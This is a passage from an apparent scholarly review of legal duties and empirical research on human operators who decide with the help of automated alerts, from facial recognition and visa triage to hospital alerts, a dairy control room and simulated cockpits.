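A police force has duties that an officer's care cannot fulfil. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force's use of live facial recognition had been unlawful. The force's policies gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer checked every match, but the judges did not accept this as a substitute for checking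 the software for bias, because people also make mistakes about identity.

A stop can be unlawful because the officer had poor reasons for it, even if the force had tested its software thoroughly. The force can also be in breach of its own duties when the officer did everything required of her.

### A visa officer's decision

Visa officers usually have more time than police officers, but they may still depend on software to tell them what a case contains. Canada's immigration department uses a program that sorts temporary visa applications made abroad by risk to decide how the department will process them (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Is This Not Enough?*). The department says that the program can find an applicant eligible in routine cases but cannot refuse anyone, and that an officer makes the final decision.

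The arrangement protects applicants from a refusal that no person has considered, but the sorting may still influence the officer's decision. An officer who knows that the software sends the easy cases elsewhere might start by treating every remaining file as suspicious, even though her decision is formally independent.

Since 2018 the department has also used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that condenses complicated files. Immigration lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on these summaries without reading the full application, and that refusals were generic and seemed unconnected to the evidence. The department replied that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Even if both points are true, they don't address the complaint, because an officer can't weigh evidence she hasn't read, such as a letter from an applicant's employer.

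Canadian government departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before introducing an automated system. Most of its questions are fixed, such as whether the system affects access to services and whether a person oversees it. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels and determines the safeguards it needs. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels.

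The department published its assessment and an outside review by the National Research Council. Das and colleagues compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Applicants still could not tell how officers had judged them, so they pooled their experiences and tried to work out the criteria. People need to know what an officer was supposed to consider before they can hold that officer to account.

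Canada's Federal Court took a different approach from the EU's judges in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), in which an applicant objected to the use of the Chinook software. The court found that an officer had made the decision, and considered only whether it was reasonable. This approach helps applicants whose refusals make no sense, because nobody needs to prove what the software did, but it helps much less when the officer followed the software and then wrote a sensible explanation.

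### A clinician's duty of care

A hospital patient in England who sues over a missed alert must show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell below the proper standard and caused them harm as a result. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a clinician generally meets the standard by acting as a responsible body of fellow professionals would. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that this body's opinion must withstand logical analysis. No rule obliges a nurse to obey an alert. If a system is known for false alarms, she could reasonably look at the patient before calling a doctor, but doing neither would be hard to defend.

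*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a Court of Appeal case from 1986, predates modern AI but raises a similar problem. A junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleading oxygen readings. He asked a senior colleague to check his work, and the colleague missed the mistake. The court held that inexperience is no excuse, because patients are entitled to the standard that the post requires. It found that the junior doctor had met that standard by asking for help, but that the senior colleague had fallen short of it.

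The House of Lords ordered a new trial in 1988 because a baby's blindness had several other possible causes. A clinician can fall below the standard of care without having caused the harm.

A patient harmed by a nurse's mistake usually sues the hospital, because English law makes employers liable for negligence by their staff at work. Even if the nurse pays no damages, she may have to explain her actions to her professional regulator, which can stop her from practising.

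### What a formal duty takes for granted

All these rules assume that the person deciding is able to decide. The conditions that recur are competence, authority to overrule the software, the information the decision depends on, and time to use it.

| Condition | How an operator might lack it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A new guard has never practised on wrong alerts | Once the AI Act's duties apply, the organisation is in breach; in English negligence law, inexperience is no excuse |
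| Authority | A nurse needs a manager's permission to dismiss an alert | The organisation breaches Article 26; the manager may share the blame |
| Information | A police officer receives a description, or a visa officer a summary | A court may find the arrest unlawful or set the refusal aside |
| Time | The passer-by will be gone in four seconds | English judges make some allowance for emergencies; the AI Act has no specific rule |

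One of the judges in *Wilsher* said that courts should be slow to find negligence when an emergency forces someone to do too many things at once. A permanent shortage of nurses is different because the hospital's managers can foresee it, so the nurse may have a good defence while the hospital has none.

The AI Act lists competence, training, authority and support, but not time. A lawyer could argue that necessary support includes enough time, but an employer could train its staff well, authorise them to override any alert, and still send them more alerts than they can examine. For example, an operator who receives forty alerts in ten minutes has 15 seconds for each one, even with no other work to do.

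Article 13 of the AI Act will require suppliers to state how accurate a system is and under what conditions it may fail. An operator also needs to know what share of alerts are correct where she works (the positive predictive value). The supplier cannot know this in advance because it depends on how common wanted people or sick patients are there. The organisation could calculate it from its own records and tell her, but Article 26 does not explicitly require this.

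However seriously an operator takes her duty, she cannot give herself access to a file or reduce the number of alerts. If she lacks the access she needs or receives too many alerts, her duty is seldom cancelled. More often, someone else becomes responsible as well, but only after harm has occurred and someone has complained.

### What a log proves

People who hold an operator to account but did not witness the decision have to rely on records. The AI Act will require systems that identify people at a distance to be able to log the time of each use, the database searched, the images that produced a match, and who verified the results. Organisations must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

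This minimum list links a match to the operator responsible for checking it, but does not include what she concluded, how long she looked, or whether glare had ruined the picture. Unless the organisation chooses to record more, the log may show a year later who was responsible for checking, but not whether she had a fair chance to check. Sign-off boxes can also leave out important details. An operator who thinks "probably him, but I'd like a better picture" may have to choose between "confirmed" and "rejected", and the record will make her look more certain than she was.

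Logs can also protect operators. If an operator received six alerts in the same minute, the logged times are evidence that nobody could have examined them properly. An inspector could use the same times to show that her employer had not given her the support it owed her. This only works if she or her representative can see the log, and if it includes the alerts she was dealing with at the time.

Record-keeping also changes the work it records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 1993 theory by Philip Agre. Agre argued that before computers can track an activity, an organisation has to divide it into units a computer can recognise and get people to work in those units. Managers then analyse the records and adjust the system.

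For face matches, a manager might divide a check into opening the alert, enlarging the pictures and choosing a result. The software then requires these steps in this order and times each one. If the manager also counts how many alerts each operator completes, operators have a reason to click through the steps quickly. The software has no step for asking a colleague for a second opinion, though that may be the most useful thing an operator does all day.

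Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. The most common reason their organisations kept records was to monitor or improve the system's performance (74%), while 47% cited monitoring or improving staff performance and only 31% cited legal or regulatory compliance. An employer that introduces a log to explain its software to a regulator can easily end up using it to supervise the people who use the software.

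More than half (58%) said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of them thought the change was for the better. Some described colleagues who became more careful and thorough. But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people who altered large amounts of data to meet their targets, then changed the data back after the audit. Another mentioned an "Orwellian feeling", and some reported that colleagues had become depressed or less focused.

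The respondents had experience in software development, and most had been in their roles for five years or less. They described their workplaces in general, not the handling of alerts, so the percentages may not apply to nurses or police officers. The survey does show that the people who create the records can manipulate them. An unusually tidy log could mean that everyone checks carefully, or that they have learned to make their records look as if they do.

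### Is a named decision-maker worth having?

The best reason to require a human decision-maker, even one who may do little more than approve what the software suggests, is that the person affected can argue with her. A traveller can tell an officer that the missing bank statement is on page 40, or a man mistaken for a suspect can show that the suspect is his twin brother. Software that compares faces or sorts files may have no way to take such explanations into account. The right to contest a decision under the GDPR would mean little if nobody could listen and change the result.

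Naming a responsible person also makes it harder for an institution to avoid responsibility by pointing to its procedures. Under *O'Hara*, an officer cannot simply pass responsibility up the chain of command, and presumably she could not pass it to a computer either. She has a legal reason to refuse to act on a match she finds unconvincing.

Critics reply that the human role is often nominal. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He thought such policies could do harm by making flawed software seem acceptable and letting agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to frontline staff. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the planned oversight works, before relying on either.

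SCHUFA gives the criticism some legal support, because the judges considered what determined the outcome rather than only the bank's formal role. That isn't a reason for the bank to remove its loan officers, since an applicant with nobody to talk to would be worse off than one whose loan officer could at least correct a wrong address. The named person's responsibility is only nominal when she cannot change the result, or when she can but does not know enough to tell when she should.

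The person who listens to the affected person need not be the operator who received the alert. A reviewer with an hour and the whole file may be able to correct a visa refusal or a suspended benefit that an overworked colleague approved in two minutes. Later review does much less for someone the police have already stopped, or for a patient whose infection has spread. In those cases, the first operator needs enough time and information when the alert arrives.

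## Measuring the operator's contribution and comparing it with judgements of responsibility

An operator may have full control over the result, no control and so be responsible only in name, or something in between. Under Douer and Meyer's formula for causal responsibility, the harder an operator's actions are to predict from the system's signals alone, the more she contributed. If someone who saw only those signals could always predict what she did, connecting the software directly to the response would have produced the same actions, and by this measure she contributed nothing.

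### How the formula works

The formula uses entropy, which in information theory means how uncertain something is. Its unit is the bit. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the toss of a coin with two heads has none, because everybody knows how it will land. If an operator acts with probability *p*, the entropy of her action is

*H*(*X*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

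Here *X* is what the operator does. Let *Y* be the system's signal, which is either an alert or no alert. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about her action that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the signal. Douer and Meyer define her responsibility as the share that remains:

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*).

Suppose that software on a hospital ward alerts a nurse in 20% of the cases it examines. She calls a doctor for 90% of the alerts, and also for 5% of the other cases, because something about the patient worries her. She therefore calls a doctor in 22% of cases (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), so *H*(*X*) is about 0.76 bits. Knowing that there was an alert leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether she called, and knowing that there was no alert leaves 0.286 bits. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.286, or about 0.32 bits. Her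 responsibility is 0.32 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.42.

A colleague who calls a doctor for every alert and at no other time scores 0, while one whose calls are unrelated to the alerts scores 1.

Given a table of how often each action and signal occur together, *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the entropy of the whole table minus the entropy of the signal, *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*). The original paper has the correct formula, but preprints of later papers on the model misprint it as *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*X*), which would give the nurse 0.37.

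Douer and Meyer also calculated the score of an ideal operator, who knows exactly how reliable the system is and combines its signal with her own observations in the best possible way. Her score depends mostly on how well she and the system can each tell the two kinds of case apart. This skill is usually measured as sensitivity, which is how far apart the two kinds look on average, in standard deviations. In Douer and Meyer's main example, the ideal operator's responsibility falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is three times as sensitive. If they are equally sensitive, she contributes 60–80% when both are poor and 40–60% when both are excellent, because a poor system gives her little useful information.

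That example was an automated weapon. The calculation ignores time, so the score was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or only had the power to stop it. The two arrangements would surely seem different to an operator with four seconds to intervene.

### Students who should have trusted the system more

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tests whether real people behave like the ideal operator. In the experiment, 60 students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors. A rectangle appeared on a screen, and the student had to accept it as sound or reject it as defective. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights of sound and defective items overlapped. A small square turned red if the system classified the item as defective and green if not.

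Students earned a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a sound item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They saw immediately whether they had been right. Half the students judged rectangles that were hard to tell apart and half judged easier ones, which let the researchers control each student's skill. Every student worked with both a weak system, right about 69% of the time, and a strong one, right about 87% of the time. Students with the harder rectangles had the same sensitivity as the weak system, and those with the easier rectangles had the same sensitivity as the strong system.

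Afterwards, students answered three questions about how much they had used the system and whether they could have done as well without it. The last column combines their answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean they thought they had contributed more themselves.

| Student | System | Ideal contribution | Actual contribution | Student's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
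| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Three of the four groups came fairly close to the ideal, but the weak students with the strong system contributed 46% when they should have contributed 12%. Student and system together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone reached 2.3, so these students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square.

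Douer and Meyer's explanation is that the weak students overestimated themselves. The weak students rated their own ability at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.3 among the strong students, so they had some idea of their limits, though apparently not enough.

This is the opposite of automation bias, and it complicates the idea that an operator should contribute as much as possible. A conscientious operator who feels obliged to contribute could make the decisions worse by doing so. However, the students had half a minute for each item, immediate feedback and nothing else to do. Two in five items were defective, whereas hardly anyone who walks past a police camera is on the watchlist. People who rarely see faults may well rely on the system more.

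A second experiment tested what happens when the system's threshold doesn't suit its user. Thirty students, all with weak skill, used two systems with the same high sensitivity. One had a threshold that matched the students' incentives. The other had such a low threshold that it caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of sound items, so only 51% of its alerts were right. An ideal operator would contribute 12% with the matching threshold and 73% with the low one. The students contributed 43% and 85%.

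They responded almost ideally to the low-threshold system's alerts but wrongly distrusted its green signals, which were right 99% of the time. They rated its ability at 3.6 out of 7, against 5.9 for the matching system, even though the two were equally good at telling the items apart. The many false alerts seem to have made the low-threshold system look less capable than it was.

Whoever sets a threshold therefore affects how much of the work falls to the operator. If a senior police officer lowers the minimum similarity score for facial recognition, the system produces more false alerts and the operator has to do more of the sorting herself. Her causal responsibility rises, even though her job description and her ability to compare faces haven't changed.

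### What the students said about their own part

The students had a good sense of their contribution. In the second experiment, they rated it at 2.3 with the matching threshold and 4.2 with the low one. Across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments, the average ratings closely followed the measured contributions (a correlation of 0.94, though from only six averages).

The students seem to have based these ratings partly on how good they thought the system was. In Douer and Meyer's statistical analysis, that opinion explained more of the ratings than the students' actual contribution did. An operator who constantly hears that the software is excellent might therefore feel that she adds little, even when she overrides it often.

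But these ratings measure reliance, not felt accountability. A student could truthfully report that she had mostly copied the coloured square and still expect to be reprimanded if the factory shipped a defective item. Nobody in the experiments had to explain a decision to anyone, so the experiments can't show whether people who contribute less also feel less answerable.

Students also rated whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". The weak students gave this 4.3 out of 7 for the strong system and 5.9 for the weak one. They rated their own contribution with the strong system at 2.5, but were still inclined on balance to call the human responsible. Douer and Meyer treated this question as a measure of how people judge somebody else. They put both sets of answers on a common scale and concluded that students judged others much as they judged themselves.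 But "remains responsible" could also refer to whose job it is. Although the two questions differ too much to compare their scores directly, the answers are consistent with people thinking that an operator did little and is still responsible.

### A false alert at a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the formula to a cheese factory in Israel. An operator and a shift supervisor watch over 30 milk tanks from a control room. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent so that it can take fresh milk. Occasionally an electrical fault makes the sensor report a full tank as empty. If the operator believes the signal and flushes the tank, the detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later the production line's output starts to come out green.

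Each tank runs dry about 4.8 times a day, so the factory has around 144 correct alerts daily. It has about one false alert a month, so 99.975% of alerts are correct.

An operator who has doubts can walk to the tank, climb a ladder and look inside. This takes 15 minutes and, if the tank is empty, costs 750 shekels in lost production. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The larger loss is so rare that it almost never justifies a look.

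Suppose the operator receives an alert and believes from memory that the tank still has milk in it. Operators at the dairy estimated that they were right about this nine times out of ten. Even so, false alerts are so uncommon that this one is still 99.775% likely to be right. The expected costs are then:

- for flushing the tank, 0.00225 × 5,040, or about 11 shekels;
- for checking it, 0.99775 × 750, or about 748 shekels.

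The cheapest policy is to flush the tank after every alert, including the ones the operator doubts. The signal then fully determines her action, so *H*(*X*|*Y*) is zero and so is her responsibility. This result applies to an operator who follows that policy; the researchers did not record what the dairy's actual operators decided.

Checking every alert would not be worthwhile. At 15 minutes each, the 144 daily checks would take 36 hours of work a day. Over a month of 27 working days, they would cost about 2.9 million shekels and prevent one loss of about 5,000 shekels.

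### Five opinions about the same worker

The researchers then described three hypothetical incidents to five employees: an operator, a shift supervisor, a production-line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. Each rated, from 0 to 100%, how responsible the control-room worker in the story was for the loss.

In the most expensive incident, the worker's supervisor had filled a tank half an hour earlier and was away on another task when the alert came. The worker flushed the tank at once, and the factory lost about 10,000 shekels. Of the five raters, the operator rated the worker's responsibility as low because alerts are reliable and so numerous. The supervisor in the group rated it as full, saying that the worker could have called the absent supervisor, and the other three raters largely agreed.

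His objection overlooks how many calls the worker would have had to make. From the control room, this alert looked like any of the nearly 3,900 others that month, and the person who knew it was different was somewhere else. The cost calculation leaves out the option of calling, which would have taken much less effort than climbing a ladder, but the worker needed a reason to call about this particular alert. A display showing when each tank was last filled might have provided one.

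In another incident, the worker was tired and flushed a tank that still held a little milk, losing 2,000 shekels. The tank had been in use for some hours, so the alert seemed plausible. The supervisor and both managers now rated the worker as only partly responsible. The production-line worker, whose colleagues have to clean up after such mistakes, still gave a rating of full responsibility. Because the loss was smaller and the alert was also more plausible, it is unclear which difference lowered the managers' ratings.

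In the remaining incident, the worker doubted an alert, climbed up to check and found the tank empty. The delay cost 750 shekels. Most of the five thought checking had been right, although it was the more expensive choice on the calculation above. The supervisor, the financial officer and the production-line worker still held the worker responsible for the delay. Workers at this dairy could apparently be held responsible for a loss whether they trusted an alert or checked it.

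Only one person in each role answered, so we cannot tell whether the answers reflect the job or the personality of the person who held it. Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. The operator was also judging an imaginary colleague, so his low rating shows how he would defend somebody in his position, which may differ from how he would feel after ruining a tank of milk himself.

### Doing the task and watching it

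The dairy's managers judged from a distance and had reasons of their own. Douer and Meyer (2022) removed most of those complications in an experiment with 30 pairs of students, reported in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. One student in each pair did the rectangle task while the other sat behind, watching the screen and every decision. The students doing the task all had weak skill, and each pair saw both a weak and a strong system.

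The students doing the task, called actors, behaved much like participants in the earlier experiments. They contributed 81% with the weak system and 49% with the strong one, compared with 69% and 12% for an ideal operator. Both members of the pair then rated the actor's contribution from 1 to 7.

| | Weak system | Strong system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actors' rating** | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
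| **Observers' rating** | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Overall, observers did not hold actors more responsible than actors held themselves. Both saw that the actor contributed less with the strong system, but the observers' ratings changed only about half as much as the actors' did. When asked at the end which system the actor had relied on more, actors said it was clearly the strong one, while observers thought the difference was slight.

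Douer and Meyer had expected observers to overrate actors' responsibility mainly with the weak system, where there were many mistakes to explain. The ratings of contribution did not show this. With the weak system, the observers' average rating was slightly lower than the actors'. Actors rated their own ability above the weak system's, although the two were equal, whereas observers who saw the weak system before the strong one rated the system at least as highly as the actor.

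An operator is in an awkward position when the system is strong. She knows that the system contributes most to the outcome, but someone watching her only partly recognises this. Douer and Meyer suggest that a more distant manager might misjudge her contribution even more. The dairy findings are consistent with this suggestion, but five opinions are too few to confirm it. The dairy paper also cites the earlier laboratory work as evidence that people generally hold others more responsible than themselves, whereas the version of that work described above found that students rated their own and others' responsibility alike.

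### What the score misses

The formula uses only the system's signals and the operator's actions, not whether the patient was really ill or the tank really empty. An operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score, because the alerts don't predict how the coin will land. The nurse in the worked example, who dismissed 10% of alerts, would score 0.42 whether those were exactly the false ones or she dismissed them because she was on a break.

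Agreement causes the reverse problem. Suppose 20% of patients are deteriorating, and a nurse who never looks at the software assesses 95% of patients correctly. The software is equally accurate, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. She scores only about 0.55, even though she made every decision herself, because she and the software often agree when both are right. An operator who studies every alert and correctly accepts them all scores 0, the same as one who clicks "accept" without looking.

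Douer and Meyer refer specifically to a person's *unique* contribution, and in that sense the scores are correct. They measure how far the signal could have replaced the operator, and a careful operator who always agrees with the system is replaceable on the cases seen so far. Her value may lie in catching a future wrong alert. A manager would therefore be making a serious mistake by treating a low score as a sign of laziness, or by rewarding operators for raising their scores.

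The score also depends on what counts as a case. In the earlier facial recognition example, cameras scanned 10,000 faces and produced 19 alerts, of which the operator accepted ten. If every face is a case, and she stops nobody without an alert, her responsibility is about 17%, because the absence of an alert determined the outcome for nearly everybody. If only the alerts are cases, her responsibility is 100%, because the signal is always the same and can't be used to predict which alerts she will accept. The lower figure is appropriate when asking who determines which members of the public the police stop, and the higher one when asking who decides what happens after an alert.

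### Judging a single decision

Account holders usually want to know about one decision, often a bad one, and they can't judge it from an average over many cases. In the dairy, for example, with the costs given above, checking a tank is worthwhile once the alert is more than about 13% likely to be false. What an operator ordinarily remembers raises that chance only to about 0.2%, so always flushing is the best policy for operators who know no more than that. But a full tank lasts about four hours, so an operator who knew for certain that this one had been filled half an hour ago would have much stronger evidence that the alert was false, and could be right to climb the ladder and check.

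Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that their formula cannot be used on a single event and offer two other measures. One concerns information. It compares three estimates of the chance that the alert is right: from the system's signal alone, from the operator's own observation alone, and from both together. Writing *D* for the distance between two estimates, the operator's share is

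*D*(both, system) ÷ [*D*(both, system) + *D*(both, own)].

If the combined estimate is close to what the operator saw herself and far from what the system indicated, most of the information came from her. The other measure is how reasonable her action was, given the combined estimate and the consequences of each possible mistake.

In one example, the system raises an alert that, taken alone, is 72% likely to be right. The operator's own observation puts the chance at 1%, and combining the two properly gives 8%. Her share of the information is 79%, although she is generally a poorer judge than the system. She dismisses the alert, which turns out to be right.

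Each correct decision earned 10 points, a false alarm lost 10 and a miss lost 20. The expected value was therefore 7.6 points for dismissing the alert and −8.4 for acting on it. Her decision to dismiss it gets the maximum score for reasonableness, although it was wrong, as such decisions will be 8% of the time. A supervisor who judged only the outcome would see that she overrode a correct warning, but she could use these measures to show that she had contributed a great deal to the decision and had decided well.

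The numbers are hard to obtain because an investigator has to know what the operator saw and how strongly it counted against the alert, and logs seldom record either. The combined estimate is also what someone reasoning ideally would have concluded, which may differ from what the operator thought.

The measure of reasonableness also has a technical weakness. It compares the chosen action with the best one by raising *e* to the power of each expected value, so the result depends on the units. For example, when the dairy worker doubts an alert from memory and goes to check, the expected extra cost is 737 shekels. That decision scores practically zero if values are counted in shekels, but about 0.48 if they are counted in thousands of shekels. An investigator would have to justify the choice of unit before anyone was disciplined based on the score.

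Other methods are based on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. One that Douer and Meyer discuss in their original paper counts how many other things would have had to change before the person's choice made a difference. If the number is *N*, the person's responsibility is 1 ÷ (*N* + 1). When a wrongful stop requires both the operator and the officer to accept a match, either could have prevented it alone, so *N* is 0 and each is fully responsible. If three people check a match, two approvals are enough, and all three approve, one person's refusal would have mattered only if another had also refused, so *N* is 1 and each scores a half. These scores need not add up to 1, which suits the problem of many hands better than dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among everyone involved. Douer and Meyer object that the method does not account for chance.

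*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses a causal model to compare an action with an alternative, calculates how much the action changed the probability of harm, and adjusts the blame for what each party knew. An investigator would still have to choose which alternative to compare the action with. For example, the dairy worker looks blameless if the only alternative was to climb the ladder, but less so if it was to make a phone call.

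### Contribution and duty

At the dairy, the formula put the worker's contribution at zero, while the supervisor held the worker 100% responsible. Douer and colleagues see a resemblance to the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain someone's behaviour by the person's character and overlook the situation. That may be part of the explanation. But the supervisor's complaint was that the worker had failed to consult the absent colleague, which is a claim about what the job required. It could be correct even if consulting would nearly always have made no difference. In three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people assigned blame for breaking norms, whether a human or a machine had broken them. If the supervisor judged in the same way, his 100% reflected the worker's failure to do what the job required, which the formula does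 not measure.

Sometimes the operator's duty matters most in judging responsibility. An immigration officer who must be satisfied of a match before approaching a passenger can't excuse a careless approach by showing that she agrees with the software 99% of the time, because her duty exists for the other 1% of cases. Her low average contribution might even result from neglecting that duty.

For the dairy worker, by contrast, it is cheaper for the employer to flush every tank, and the factory depends on operators doing so about 144 times a day. Holding one of them fully responsible for the monthly false alert means demanding a check that the factory could not afford and nobody had time to do. *What's my role?* (2024) uses the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for a system's output in this way.

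An employer could calculate the operator's contribution before anything goes wrong. If even an ideal operator would contribute almost nothing, making her the final decision-maker will not prevent many mistakes. Better information, such as the time a tank was last filled or a clearer picture of a face, might prevent more. Without that information, the employer could automate the response and take responsibility for the occasional ruined tank of milk. Automating an arrest is harder to accept because the person affected may need somebody to argue with.

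## Laboratory experiments on accountability and automated advice

Douer and Meyer did not hold the students in their experiments accountable. Other researchers have held some participants accountable but not others, or have varied how much choice an automated system left participants.

This work began in aviation. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied automation bias with NASA and distinguished two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the software did not alert them to it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

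### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, measured how common both errors were. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced each event and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

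Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, so blind trust doesn't explain these errors well. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

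Accountability was a natural remedy to try because psychologists already knew it could reduce other biases. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots more accountable than others had no significant effect on their performance.

The pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance, and for how they used the automation, were more likely to check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had earlier described the same pattern among students and commercial pilots in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996).

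The experiment does not prove that a rule has no effect until people feel accountable, though that may be true. The researchers controlled which pilots were made accountable, but not which pilots felt accountable. A conscientious pilot might both check the instruments and say he feels accountable, without either causing the other. A pilot who knew he had flown well might also have been readier to say afterwards that he felt accountable. The researchers compared pilots by how accountable they felt only after seeing the data, so the result is more likely to be due to chance.

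The results also do not rule out that imposed accountability sometimes works. Examiners test airline pilots throughout their careers, so even those in the comparison group may have felt accountable.

When the pilots in the 1998 study described how they had decided, they also often "remembered" signs that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An operator asked to explain why she accepted a false face match might similarly recall a scar that neither picture shows. Even if she were completely honest, her supervisor would get a wrong idea of how she decided.

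*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment that varied what participants were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for speed did not have the same benefit. Because the researchers assigned what each participant was accountable for, the results are better evidence than a correlation would be that accountability itself reduced the errors.

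Accuracy is an outcome, so the result doesn't fit well with early research that favoured judging people on their process rather than their outcomes. The task may explain the discrepancy. In the experiments on automated advice, participants who worried about accuracy could usually check an instrument that was always right and quick to read, whereas an operator comparing two blurred faces has no such instrument.

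The finding about speed should concern managers who count how many alerts each operator clears, because their operators could feel strongly accountable and still make as many mistakes as before.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, noticed that experimenters had usually been present as authority figures, whereas most workers do not have a supervisor beside them all day. He had 40 people play a computer simulation with an automated partner, telling half to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both partners' scores.

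They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins wrote this question himself because he could find no existing measure of accountability. It may have measured confidence instead, since someone can expect an interview and still feel unprepared for it. His results are also tentative because he compared 11 measures in a small sample.

### Telling people that they are responsible

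A simpler measure is to remind operators that the decision is theirs. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested such a reminder on people choosing between job applicants with the help of an AI system. One group received general information about the system. A second group also learned that the system could make errors, and a third also learned that they were responsible for the decision.

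The researchers measured how thoroughly participants checked the system's recommendations. People who had read about errors checked more than those who had received only general information. People who had read about their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

The difference between formal responsibility and felt accountability may explain this result. The reminder stated the participants' duty, but it did not introduce anyone who would ask about, judge or act on their decisions. A warning about errors at least gives people a reason to expect that checking will find some. The experiment did not test this explanation, and a reminder from a real employer, who can dismiss people, might have more effect.

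This would mean that telling a nurse "this system gives false alarms for patients who have just had surgery" improves her checking more than telling her "you remain responsible for the patient". The warning about false alarms also helps her decide which alerts to check.

### A drone overseer with fewer options

Operators often can't choose freely, even when they are alert and well informed. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects operators' sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online to oversee a delivery drone and analysed the answers of 274.

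Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. Thirty seconds into each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signaled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe. Some participants could choose from all six actions, while others had four, two or one. For the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would fail at least once. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements about their own moral responsibility and that of the AI system and its developer. They also rated whether they had caused the crash and whether they had known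 enough.

Participants with one option felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six. The other three groups did not differ detectably from one another. By a rough estimate from the published test statistics, the number of options accounted for 36% of the variation in how participants ranked on their own responsibility, 21% on having caused the crash and 7% on having known enough.

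These participants felt less responsible, but they did not clearly hold anyone else more responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The paper's summary reports the same for the AI system, although its detailed results include a small difference between participants with one option and those with six.

Participants with one option also made the fastest and most accurate decisions, as expected, since the system had removed every wrong answer. More surprisingly, people with two options were no more accurate than people with six. Faas and colleagues see some promise in removing bad options while leaving a meaningful choice, because this did not weaken the feeling of responsibility, but in their experiment it did not improve safety either.

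Even participants with one option could refuse it. Across all four groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. An operator who receives a face match has more of a choice, because rejecting the match lets the person walk on. A nurse who needs a manager's permission to dismiss an alert is more like the participants with one option.

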